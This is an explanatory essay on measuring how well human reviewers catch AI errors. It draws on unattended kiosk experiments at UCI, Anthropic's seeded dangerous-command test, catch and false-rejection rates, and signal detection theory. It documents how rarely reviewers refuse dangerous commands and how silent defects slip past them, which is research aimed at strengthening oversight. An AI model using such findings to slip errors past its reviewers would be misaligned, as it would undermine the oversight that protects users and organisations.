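# Unattended, automated experiments as a measure of how well people catch AI errors

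## What an unattended experiment is and what it would have to measure

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often have a person check its output before anyone acts on it. For example, a programmer approves the commands a coding assistant is about to run, and a radiologist reviews scans in which a diagnostic program has marked a possible bleed. These checks protect people only to the extent that reviewers notice the AI's errors, so someone needs to measure how often they do. One possible method is the unattended experiment, in which a machine replaces the experimenter by giving the instructions, presenting the task and recording what the participant does. Computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) built a version of it in 2014 to study human error in security tasks, such as pairing two devices over Bluetooth. They did not design it to test how well people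 review AI output, and whether it suits that purpose depends on what it removes from an ordinary experiment and what one wants to know about the reviewer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to override an output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The article contains no figure for how many errors an overseer has to catch, so a company that wants to show that its oversight works will need a measure from elsewhere.

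Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has already run one large test of how often people refuse a dangerous command. It sells a coding agent called Claude Code, which in manual mode asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous commands, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results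 while announcing that an automated check would take over most such approvals, so a low refusal rate supported its case. The testers were also working on code that was not their own, and had less to lose than a developer on a real project.

### Attended and unattended experiments

An experiment is unattended if no experimenter is present, in person or by live link, to instruct, watch or step in while a participant takes part. Otherwise it is attended. Building the equipment beforehand or reviewing recordings afterwards does not make a study attended. Developmental psychologists make nearly the same distinction between "moderated" and "unmoderated" studies, as in *Organizing the Methodological Toolbox*.

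Unattended experiments come in two main forms. A kiosk experiment runs on fixed equipment in a physical place. *The Effect of Visual Noise on The Completion of Security Critical Tasks* (Kaczmarek, Kobsa and colleagues, 2014) described the first one at UCI, where a life-size video of an experimenter replaced the live one. An online experiment runs on the participant's own device, usually through a paid recruitment platform.

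Four properties are easily confused here, though each can occur without the others: automated instructions, the absence of an experimenter, a remote participant, and a participant who does not know a study is under way.

An experiment can automate its instructions and still be attended. *A Tale of Three Platforms* describes a task for preschool children that researchers ran in person, over Zoom and on Lookit, an online platform for studies with no live experimenter. In the Zoom sessions, each child watched a recording of one experimenter presenting the task, while a second experimenter, live on the call, paused the video whenever the child had to answer. The researchers chose this arrangement so that the delivery would be consistent and a live person could still hold the child's interest and adapt.

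Whether a test is remote is a separate question from whether it is supervised. *Online psychological testing* (Macqueen, Howe and Power, 2018) sets out the modes of test administration that the psychologist Dave Bartram proposed. His 2010 version includes two unsupervised modes ("open" and "controlled"), supervised testing, which may be remote or local, and testing at a fully managed centre. A candidate at home with a proctor on the webcam is remote but supervised, while a student alone at the UCI kiosk was on site with nobody watching live.

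Awareness is the property that people most often assume an unattended experiment has, and it usually lacks it. The economist John List treats awareness as a design feature of its own. In the model that List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, uses, a person chooses the action that maximises

U = (1 − ψ) · π + ψ · M

where π is the income or convenience that the action brings, M is its moral or social-image value, and ψ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on M. List assumes that ψ is higher when people know that someone is studying them. For a reviewer of AI output, π would favour a quick approval and M a careful look. Sending the experimenter out of the room may lower ψ somewhat, but a participant who has signed up for a study and expects payment still knows that someone will examine the result. On this model, reviewers in a study should be more careful than the same reviewers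 at work, other things being equal. The knowledge did not do much for Anthropic's testers, who knew that they were under evaluation, though not on what, and 86% of whom approved the dangerous command.

The table places four kinds of study on the four properties.

| Kind of study | Automated instructions | No experimenter present | Participant elsewhere | Participant unaware of a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
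| Kiosk experiment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Online experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video-supervised session | Sometimes | No | Yes | No |
| Field log | None given | Yes | Yes | Usually |

A field log records what people do in their ordinary work, such as the approvals behind Anthropic's 97%. It is not an experiment, because the researcher changes nothing. If the researcher randomly varied something in that work without telling anyone, the result would be what List calls a natural field experiment. In *Lights, Camera, Action!*, the second UCI study, Berg, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2017) wrote that their ideal would be a security experiment at a busy cash machine, whose users would learn of it only afterwards. This is close to a natural field experiment, but they expected serious ethical and logistical obstacles. Anthropic's 1,053 sessions were not a natural field experiment, because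 the testers had agreed to be in a study. The sessions count as unattended only if nobody from the vendor watched, and the announcement does not mention whether anyone did.

### Human oversight and error detection

Approving a command is a small part of what regulators and researchers mean by human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

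The framework has three forms of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the edge of its competence, as a driver takes the wheel. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person overrides wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that human and AI together do better than either would alone.

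The question about unattended experiments concerns error detection, which can be tested with only a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and a record of what the reviewer did with each. Handover depends on how well someone has followed a situation as it developed, which is hard to reproduce in a short session with a stranger. Synergy needs two further measurements, of the person working alone and of the AI working alone. An error-detection test covers only what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, the checking of single outputs before they do harm. It leaves out the developer who watches for a slow decline in a system's performance and the compliance officer who enforces rules across a whole hospital.

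The choice of reviewer is less settled. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) allows for doctors or judges who assess individual outputs in their own field, and for people trained to spot AI failures who have no expertise in the task. Results from an experiment on one group may not hold for the other.

Reviewers' own accounts of how closely they check, and counts of their clicks, can be poor measures of how well they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it had a defect that still passed the automatic checks, and in others the checks visibly failed. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the defects that passed, and were often highly confident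 when they did. Their activity was also a poor guide, because some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect and others misread the evidence in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

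### Seeded errors and the two rates

To compare the reviewer's decisions with the truth, the researcher has to know which outputs are wrong. Researchers usually solve this by placing mistakes, called seeded errors, in AI output on purpose. They then calculate the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

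Suppose a reviewer, Ana, reads ten AI translations, and researchers have put a mistake into two of them. Ana rejects one of the two bad translations and two of the eight good ones. Her catch rate is 50% and her false rejection rate is 25%. Ben reads the same ten, rejects both bad translations and one good one, and so has a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 12.5%. Ben is clearly the better reviewer, yet each of them approved seven translations out of ten, and a field log that recorded only approvals could not tell them apart. The catch rate would not be enough by itself either, since a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. (The eight "good" translations also have to be good. AI output contains mistakes that nobody planted, and a reviewer who finds one should not lose marks for it.)

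In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts marked how far they agreed with the system's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught more of the larger errors: 29% of those off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A catch rate therefore depends on the errors as well as the people, and a researcher can raise or lower it by planting different errors. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even where they disagreed with the AI, so researchers have to decide in advance whether noticing an error counts as a catch or only acting on it does.

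Anthropic's 13.6% is also a catch rate. Each tester saw one seeded error, so the figure is the share of testers who caught an error and doesn't show how reliable any one tester was. The announcement doesn't give a false rejection rate for the testers.

### Three promised advantages and two feared losses

Berg and colleagues claimed that their unattended set-up made experiments more uniform, easier to scale, and much less of a financial and logistical burden. All three benefits are attractive for studies with seeded errors, which need hundreds of participants if mistakes are rare or if each person can see only one before becoming suspicious. With that many participants, an experimenter's time soon becomes the limit.

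The benefits do not all have the same cause, though. Uniformity comes from the recording, so a researcher can get it without leaving the participant alone. The Zoom sessions with preschoolers, for example, had a fixed presentation and an experimenter on the call. Even a fixed script may not give everyone the same experiment, since people can misunderstand it or take part in a noisy room. Scale and low cost depend more directly on the experimenter's absence, but some of the saving may be lost later. In the developmental studies that *Organizing the Methodological Toolbox* covers, researchers had to code the recordings from unmoderated sessions afterwards.

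Running an experiment at scale can also make its measurements less precise. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* compares a supervised laboratory eye-tracking experiment on 16 people with an unsupervised online one on 1,276. The average error in locating a person's gaze was at most half a degree in the laboratory and 4.17 degrees online. The paper attributes much of the gap to supervision, but the laboratory also used a specialised eye-tracker while online participants used their own webcams, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of supervision.

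The worry about unattended experiments is that they give up control over participants' attention and motivation. Without an experimenter, nobody can see in the moment that a participant has picked up a phone, or remind someone who has stopped trying. Psychologists have argued for years about how this affects the data. *A New Remote Guided Method for Supervised Web-Based Cognitive Testing* cites large web studies of memory and perception in which anonymous, unpaid and unsupervised volunteers produced data similar to laboratory data in average performance and spread. It also cites work that found distraction and a lack of control over surroundings in most online studies.

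That dispute is about tasks such as remembering a list, where an inattentive participant is a nuisance and the researcher would like to remove the data. In a study of error detection, the researcher wants to count a bored reviewer who approves a wrong output, provided that the boredom resembles the boredom of the job. Ditz and colleagues warn that poor working conditions can reduce an overseer's motivation and attention, and so weaken the oversight itself. An experimenter who keeps every participant alert could remove the lapses that the study is meant to find, while leaving participants unattended could add lapses that come from low pay and indifference to someone else's study.

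## The Bluetooth and CAPTCHA experiments that ran without an experimenter

The UCI researchers removed the experimenter because they needed many participants. They wanted to measure how often people make errors in security tasks and whether noise or light in the room affects the error rate. Kaczmarek and colleagues expected errors to be rare, and they needed new participants for each distraction because someone who had experienced one might be on guard for the next. Berg and colleagues quote an earlier study of pairing methods in which even one "fatal" error among 40 users was considered unacceptable for a security product.

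Two of the resulting studies asked people to pair Bluetooth devices, one with unexpected sounds and one with unexpected lights. Another asked them to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. *Usability of Security Critical Protocols Under Adversarial Noise*, Kaczmarek's doctoral dissertation on the whole series, also covers a task in which people enter a short authentication string, a brief code used to verify a connection. The sound study has two titles, one of which includes "visual noise" although the distractions were all sounds. Kaczmarek, Kobsa and colleagues (2015) presented the same work at a security symposium as *An Unattended Study of Users Performing Security Critical Tasks Under Adversarial Noise*.

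### A session at the kiosk

The kiosk stood in a quiet corner on the top floor of a campus building. It had a touch-sensitive whiteboard about five feet wide, a projector, a webcam, and speakers in front of and behind the participant. For the light study, the researchers added four ceiling bulbs that a program could change in colour and brightness.

A participant in the light study began by pressing a large button on the wall. A life-size recording of an experimenter then appeared on the board and gave 45 seconds of instructions. Participants learned within the first 15 seconds that they would be pairing their own device, which left them half a minute to switch on Bluetooth. They then had up to three minutes to connect to a computer that was out of sight in the office behind the wall. During the attempt, the bulbs switched to one randomly chosen effect or stayed as they were. Finally, participants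 used the board as a touch screen to enter demographic details and an email address for their reward, an Amazon coupon. The session took five to ten minutes.

The sound study ran in almost the same way. Participants had two minutes to pair their device, and those who failed could try once more. The coupon was worth 5 dollars. The recruitment posters advertised a brief "Usability Study" and did not mention security or noise.

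The pairing task includes a security check called compare-and-confirm. Two devices connecting for the first time share no secret, so an attacker within radio range could pose as each device to the other and relay their messages. To detect this, each device computes a six-digit number from the messages it has exchanged and displays it, and the user confirms the connection only if the two numbers match. With an attacker in the middle, the numbers would almost always differ, since two random six-digit numbers match only one time in a million. At the kiosk, one number appeared on the participant's phone and the other on the board. These numbers always matched, so the studies counted failures to finish the pairing, not acceptances of a wrong number.

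Berg and colleagues considered this an ideal task for a kiosk because participants did not have to reveal or invent a password, and the decision took a single button press. They asked people to bring their own devices because an unfamiliar phone would have led to accidental mistakes, and nobody was there to train people to use it. Someone might also have stolen a supplied phone. This made the setup somewhat less uniform, since the 169 participants in the light study brought 152 smartphones, 13 tablets and 4 laptops, and their menus varied.

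### What sounds and lights did to pairing

The sound study tested 147 people as they paired their devices. Forty did so in silence, and the other 107 heard a crying baby, a hammer, a helicopter or a circular saw at 67 to 80 decibels. On their first attempt, 13 of the people in silence failed, compared with 7 of those who heard a sound. The researchers had expected the noise to make people perform worse.

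The light study, with 169 people, used red, blue and yellow-green light, either steady or flickering once a second. After the surprising result of the sound study, Berg and colleagues predicted that lights would also reduce failures and leave completion times unchanged. Both predictions were wrong. Between 11 and 13 of every 20 people failed under flickering light, compared with 15 of 47 in the control group, and those who succeeded under any coloured light took far longer.

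The rates in the table are calculated from the counts of people because the printed rates contain errors. For example, Kaczmarek and colleagues give 34% for the silent group, but 13 out of 40 is 32.5%. The times are averages for people who succeeded.

| Study | Distraction | Failed / tested | Failure rate | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | 13 / 40 | 32.5% | 34.4 |
| Sound | Crying baby | 1 / 24 | 4.2% | 31.1 |
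| Sound | Hammering | 3 / 36 | 8.3% | 28.8 |
| Sound | Helicopter | 1 / 25 | 4.0% | 31.3 |
| Sound | Circular saw | 2 / 22 | 9.1% | 38.5 |
| Light | None | 15 / 47 | 31.9% | 34.5 |
| Light | Steady red | 9 / 20 | 45.0% | 87.8 |
| Light | Flickering red | 11 / 20 | 55.0% | 90.4 |
| Light | Steady blue | 6 / 20 | 30.0% | 106.4 |
| Light | Flickering blue | 12 / 20 | 60.0% | 91.3 |
| Light | Steady yellow-green | 12 / 22 | 54.5% | 90.3 |
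| Light | Flickering yellow-green | 13 / 20 | 65.0% | 90.3 |

About a third of the people who faced no distraction failed, although the error was supposed to be rare. Some people did not know how to pair a device, which Kaczmarek and colleagues saw in the recordings, and this was probably a more important cause than lack of time. People who succeeded without a distraction needed about 34 seconds on average, and the undistracted failure rate was nearly the same with a three-minute limit as with a two-minute one. Of the 20 people in the sound study who failed at first, the counts imply that only three tried again, all successfully. Confusion and giving up therefore seem to account for a good deal of the failure rate, along with any lapses of attention.

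The completion times in the light study are also hard to interpret. Berg and colleagues saw in the recordings that people often looked up from their phones at the lights. The delay frequently made the phone leave its pairing menu, so they had to start again. Part of the slowdown therefore comes from the phone's timeout, and a task without one might have shown a much smaller effect.

Even so, the slowdown is suspiciously large. Successful participants took an average of 106 seconds under steady blue light (standard deviation 17) and 34.5 seconds in the control group (standard deviation 12). If the times followed the usual bell curve, almost everyone under the blue light was slower than almost everyone in the control group. Yet the blue light did not raise the failure rate. If the light distracted only some people, the times under it should be a mix of quick and slow. Because nearly the whole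 group was slower, something else may have differed between those sessions and the control sessions.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

Both papers compared each distraction separately with the control group. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one of them will look significant by luck. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. For the four sounds this gives 0.0125. Kaczmarek and colleagues wrote that all four differences in failure rate passed, but the p-values they printed were 0.03 for the baby, 0.01 for the hammer, 0.01 for the helicopter and 0.03 for the saw. At most two of these pass. (The p-values look unreliable in any case, since the baby and the helicopter had almost identical counts.)

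The light study has the same problem. Its p-values for flickering light were 0.04 for red, 0.03 for blue and 0.01 for yellow-green. Berg and colleagues corrected for these three comparisons and reported that all three differences held, but the corrected threshold is about 0.017, which only yellow-green meets. They had also tested three steady lights, and correcting for all six comparisons would have lowered the threshold to about 0.008.

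Berg, Kobsa and Tsudik (2017) later collected all of the pairing results in a project poster, *The Effect of Sensory Stimuli on the Performance of Security-Critical Tasks*, which compares eleven distractions with a single control group of 47. Correcting for eleven comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0045. The smallest p-value on the poster is 0.01, so none of the differences in failure rate is significant after the correction.

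The distractions may still have had an effect, because the Bonferroni correction is strict and most of the groups had only 20 to 25 people. With 20 people, an observed failure rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. Pooling the groups makes better use of the data. Of the people who heard one of the original four sounds, 6.5% failed, against 32.5% of those in silence, a gap that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand studies. The three flickering lights together had a failure rate of 60%, against 32% for the control group, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred studies. These calculations were made after the fact and assume that the groups differed only in the distraction. They still make it fairly plausible that something about the noisy and flickering sessions affected performance, but it is unclear whether a particular colour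 or sound mattered.

The poster added a pairing condition showing that not all sounds help. When participants heard a "looming" sound, one that seems to come closer, 13 out of 21 failed (62%). The researchers concluded that static sounds improve performance and changing stimuli make it worse. They explained this with the Yerkes–Dodson law, an old idea in psychology that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. On this account, a person alone in a quiet corridor is under-stimulated, so a steady noise sharpens their attention, while a flickering light or an approaching sound pushes their arousal past the best level.

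This explanation can fit almost any result. If a distraction helps, the person must have been below the best level of arousal, and if it hurts, it must have pushed them above that level. Neither pairing study measured arousal, and the researchers' expectations were wrong in both. Kaczmarek concludes in the dissertation that a related arousal model covers the whole series. A better test would be to predict the effect of a new sound before anyone hears it.

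### The CAPTCHA study

When Berg and colleagues chose Bluetooth pairing for the light study, they were concerned that CAPTCHAs vary so much in difficulty that error rates and completion times would differ widely even without a distraction. They still used CAPTCHAs in a later study of sounds, which was also automated. Although people usually solve CAPTCHAs on their own computers, the researchers ran the study on their own equipment because they could not have controlled what participants heard at home. One participant might have muted the sound, and another might have been wearing headphones at a harmful volume.

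In the 2017 poster, the average time to complete a challenge was 5.60 seconds without a distraction, 4.87 with a babbling brook and 5.39 with a crying baby. Answers were slower with more complex sounds, averaging 7.41 seconds with rapidly changing natural sounds, 7.78 with looming sounds and 7.32 with "Stroop interference", in which irrelevant information competes with the information a person needs. The times varied, as the group had worried they would, with a standard deviation of 4.07 seconds in the control condition and 8.13 seconds under Stroop interference, where it exceeded the average.

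The poster does not give the number of participants. Its statistics imply about 350 to 370 timed answers in each comparison, but that is almost certainly the number of puzzles, not people. If every answer had come from a different person, the study would have needed about a thousand participants, far more than the group had managed to recruit for pairing. A slow typist who solves ten puzzles contributes ten slow times, and treating those as independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

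The slowdowns with looming and rapidly changing sounds remain significant after correction for five comparisons, based on the poster's figures. The slowdown with Stroop interference is no longer significant (p = 0.012 against a threshold of 0.01), and the crying baby made no clear difference.

The only apparent improvement, with the babbling brook, is also doubtful because the printed statistics are inconsistent. The poster reports a t-value of 2.40, where t is the size of a difference relative to the variation expected by chance. But the averages, standard deviations and number of answers printed beside it allow a maximum of about 1.5, however the answers were divided between the two groups. One of the printed numbers must be wrong. If it is the t-value, the experiment provides no good evidence that simple sounds help people solve CAPTCHAs. The poster also reports only times, so it does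 not show whether people who heard the complex sounds made more mistakes or were just slower.

### What the researchers gained

Berg and colleagues ran the light study at the kiosk around the clock for five months, and people could walk up without an appointment. The 169 sessions took five to ten minutes each, or only 14 to 28 hours in total. In an attended study, an experimenter would have spent those hours with participants and many more scheduling them or waiting for them to arrive. Coupons for all 147 people in the sound study would have cost only 735 dollars.

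Every participant also saw the same recording, so no experimenter could grow tired or explain the task better to one person than to another. During the studies, the researchers only had to recalibrate the volume and lights occasionally and repair minor damage.

People still had to do some of the work later. The system could reject a phone it had already paired with, but not a person who returned with a different phone, so someone had to find those people in the video recordings. The researchers also used the recordings to look for groups and for participants with an obvious visual or hearing impairment. They could not screen for impairments in advance, because a poster that asked for good hearing would have hinted at what the study was about.

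None of the studies included an attended version of the same task, so the claims about uniformity and cost rest on the researchers' experience of running the kiosk. The researchers did not publish a comparison of the hours spent. Kaczmarek and colleagues cited earlier work in which online and laboratory studies gave similar results, but acknowledged that they knew of no earlier unattended experiment at a physical site.

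### What went wrong at the kiosk

People often came with friends. In the sound study, Kaczmarek and colleagues discarded 29 pairs or groups because people may perform a simple task better when others are watching. Some visitors took part at the same time or advised one another on how to finish the task. The researchers considered an enclosed space with a turnstile that would admit one person at a time, but fire regulations ruled it out.

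The announcements, signs and recorded instructions for the light study all told participants to come alone. This time 37 groups turned up. Berg and colleagues kept the first person in each group and discarded the rest, who had watched someone else do the task and were faster and more accurate. Of the 169 people in the results, 37 (22%) had therefore come with others. Their failure rate was 49%, against 45% for people who came alone. The researchers took this as a sign that company made no difference to the first person, but with so few groups the true gap could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

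Several people came back with another device, presumably to collect a second coupon. In the light study, they did so despite explicit instructions not to. Kaczmarek and colleagues considered announcing that they would review the videos and refuse to pay anyone who took part twice, but they thought this would remind honest participants of the camera and might change how they behaved.

Confusion was harder to deal with because it affected the results directly. Some people did not know how to pair a phone or were unsure what they were supposed to do at the kiosk. They could not replay the instructions or get a more detailed version for beginners. An experimenter in the room would have noticed and could have helped or recorded why they failed. The kiosk just recorded a failure, and the researchers had to watch the video to learn the reason, if they could tell at all. Quite a few participants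 also struggled to enter their email address at the end. The board had only shown them pictures until then, so they may not have realised they could touch it.

The recordings did not always show what participants had noticed. Some people turned their heads towards the lights or made a remark, but Berg and colleagues could not tell which of the others had missed the distraction and which had seen it and carried on. A short question at the end might have helped.

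The researchers also limited the flicker to one cycle per second for safety. A fast strobe light would probably have had a stronger effect, and a real attacker might use one. But it can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and nobody was at the kiosk to screen participants or help if someone had a seizure.

The method was meant to make large studies easier, but its most serious problem was running out of participants. The sound study relied on posters near the building entrance. The same students passed them every day, and participation dwindled until it stopped after six weeks. The 147 participants were just enough for four sounds and a silent group. Testing one more sound would have required about 25 more people, and the researchers could not find them.

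For the light study, Berg and colleagues also sent emails, handed out fliers and asked lecturers to promote the experiment. They recruited 169 people over five months, or about eight a week, compared with about 25 a week in the sound study. Testing another colour, both steady and flickering, would have required at least 40 more people from a pool they described as "nearly-depleted".

In both studies, about 95% of participants were of college age and roughly 70% or more were men, as one would expect in a part of campus that houses computer science and engineering. The researchers suggested that a shopping mall or a stadium would attract a more varied group. They did not think the kiosk could move there, because its expensive equipment would be hard to protect and background noise would interfere with the sounds they wanted to test.

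## From finishing a task to catching an AI error

The Bluetooth studies at UCI counted people who failed to finish pairing in time. Because the codes always matched, nobody could make the mistake that comparing them is meant to prevent, which is confirming a connection when the codes differ. Berg and colleagues proposed testing this in future work by showing people codes that did not match. A study of human oversight needs such a test because its main concern is reviewers who approve something wrong, which a count of people who ran out of time does not measure.

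### Safe errors, fatal errors and unfinished tasks

Earlier research on pairing named both ways of getting the comparison wrong. In *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Methods*, Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan (2007) called it a safe error when a user rejects a pairing that was fine, and a fatal error when a user accepts one that had failed. The user has to try again after a safe error, but a fatal error may connect the phone to an attacker.

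In *A comparative study of secure device pairing methods*, Kumar, Saxena and colleagues (2009) measured fatal and safe errors with 20 people, who tried 13 pairing methods on two Nokia phones. When participants compared numbers, they saw one pair that matched and four that differed in one digit or several. The fatal error rate was 10%. When they compared images, the error rate was 15%, but these were safe errors, which let no attacker in. Counting all errors together would therefore wrongly rank comparing images as the worse method.

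A completion failure is a separate outcome from a safe or fatal error. At the kiosk, a participant who could not find the Bluetooth menu and one who rejected matching codes and gave up would both have counted as failing to pair. The effect of an unfinished review of AI output depends on what happens to the output next. If it goes out automatically when nobody objects in time, an unfinished review does as much harm as a wrong approval. If it waits in a queue, the result is a delay. An experiment should therefore record approvals, rejections and unfinished reviews separately.

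Kumar and colleagues also describe the "rushing user", who skips through the security step to start using the headset sooner. With any method that asks users to compare two codes and press a button, rushing users can press the button without looking at the codes. They cannot skip the step if they have to transfer the code between the devices themselves, because the devices will not connect until they do. Approving AI output often takes a single button press, so it has the same weakness as comparing codes.

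A user who rushed would have looked ideal on the UCI measure, both quick and successful. Kaczmarek and colleagues promised the coupon for successful completion. If researchers added mismatched codes and kept that promise, they would be rewarding people for confirming the mismatched codes.

### The invoice test

Suppose a company uses an AI system to read suppliers' invoices and enter the total to pay. A reviewer sees each invoice beside the AI's figure and presses approve or reject. If an invoice is for 1,480 dollars and the AI has entered 1,840, approving that figure is a fatal error. Rejecting a correct figure is a safe error. Researchers who plant the wrong totals know the right answer to every item, so a program can run and score the whole session.

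Two online studies come close to this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, checked carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence that gave a value "according to the AI". The researchers had manipulated these values by hand and had experts' answers to compare with the participants' responses. They aimed for 3,200 participants.

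*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had 162 people on Prolific each judge whether 15 AI-generated answers about three articles were correct. A session took 17 minutes on average and paid 12 dollars an hour, so the 2,430 judgments cost about 550 dollars in wages. The researchers excluded articles for which a participant did not seem to use the supporting information, and they replaced anyone with two or more such articles. These exclusions make sense when comparing information tools, but when measuring oversight they would remove the reviewers who approve without looking, and the catch rate would probably come out too high.

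The invoice test has to include correct totals. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, and participants would soon notice that every total was wrong and stop comparing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well job candidates work with AI, argues that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. It recommends including statements that are surprising but true. In the invoice test, one could be a correct total of zero for an order that a credit note cancelled out. A reviewer who read the invoice would approve this total instead of rejecting it because it looked odd.

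### Separating skill from readiness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong totals from correct ones, or just by rejecting more of them. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Gaube and colleagues use it to describe how people monitor an AI system. In their account, an overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to step in.

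The reviewer judges how suspicious the total on each invoice looks. Wrong totals look more suspicious on average, but a smudged digit can make a correct total look doubtful, and a total with two swapped digits can look fine. The reviewer rejects every total that looks more suspicious than some threshold, k.

The usual model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for correct and wrong totals. The average is 0 for correct totals and d′ for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations. The false rejection rate, F, is then the share of the correct curve that lies above k, and the catch rate, H, is the share of the wrong curve that lies above k. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting one from the other gives the reviewer's sensitivity:

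d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The second measure, the criterion c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = k − d′/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A negative c means the reviewer rejects readily, and a positive c means the reviewer needs strong evidence before rejecting. The table shows both measures for two imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Catch rate (H) | False rejection rate (F) | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
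|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Daniel | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.84 | −0.67 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

Carla and Daniel are almost equally good at telling wrong totals from correct ones, but Daniel catches more errors because he rejects totals on weaker evidence. If they each review 200 invoices, of which 20 are wrong, Daniel catches 16 errors and Carla catches 12. Daniel also rejects 45 correct totals, while Carla rejects 18.

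Which of them a company should prefer depends on the cost of each mistake. Peh and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. If one ignores any separate benefit from right decisions, a reviewer should reject a total when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong total as from a correct one, where

β = (share correct / share wrong) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error)

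When one invoice in ten is wrong, Carla's threshold is best if a missed error is about four times as bad as a false rejection, and Daniel's is best if it is about ten times as bad. If a false rejection takes a few minutes of a colleague's time and a missed error loses hundreds of dollars, both should probably reject more invoices.

The same arithmetic can be applied to Anthropic's testers, 13.6% of whom refused a plainly dangerous command. Their false rejection rate is unknown, but if they refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, as often as ordinary users decline a prompt, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. The testers would then have been both poor at recognising danger and extremely reluctant to refuse anything. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold (c = 0), they would have refused about 65% of the dangerous commands and 35% of the harmless ones. This is only an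 illustration, since the 3% comes from other people doing other work, but it suggests that better training in spotting dangerous commands would solve only part of the problem.

The distinction also matters when redesigning a review screen. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers how language models that review recommendations respond to a long, rigorous-looking record of steps. The record might make the reviewing model gullible, which would lower d′. Or it might make the model more doubtful, which would push c towards rejection and increase false rejections without necessarily changing d′. Researchers could test both predictions on human reviewers by varying how much of the AI's working they see.

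When a reviewer catches every error or none, the catch rate is 1 or 0 and z is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items. A reviewer who catches four errors out of four has a corrected catch rate of 0.90, and one who catches 20 out of 20 has 0.98. Because the correction depends on the number of items, researchers should compare people who reviewed the same number. With a single seeded error, as in Anthropic's test, the corrected rate can only be 0.25 or 0.75, so researchers can learn almost nothing about the individual from it.

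### Defects that pass the checks

Unlike an invoice reviewer, a programmer who reviews an AI's code often does not know where to look or what the right answer would look like, so the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues is a good test of whether the same approach still works. It took place in an attended laboratory, where each participant completed six tasks over two rounds. Two tasks had correct code, two had a silent defect (one that passed the automatic checks) and two had a visible failure. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

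Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), but success varied widely between tasks. Only 1 of 12 people (8%) fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended, while 9 of 12 (75%) fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. The researchers had not seen this gap in pilot testing. Because the 39% is an average over six defects, a different six could easily have produced a very different figure.

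Participants with more Python skill also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they left the defect in place, so confidence was little help in finding the misses.

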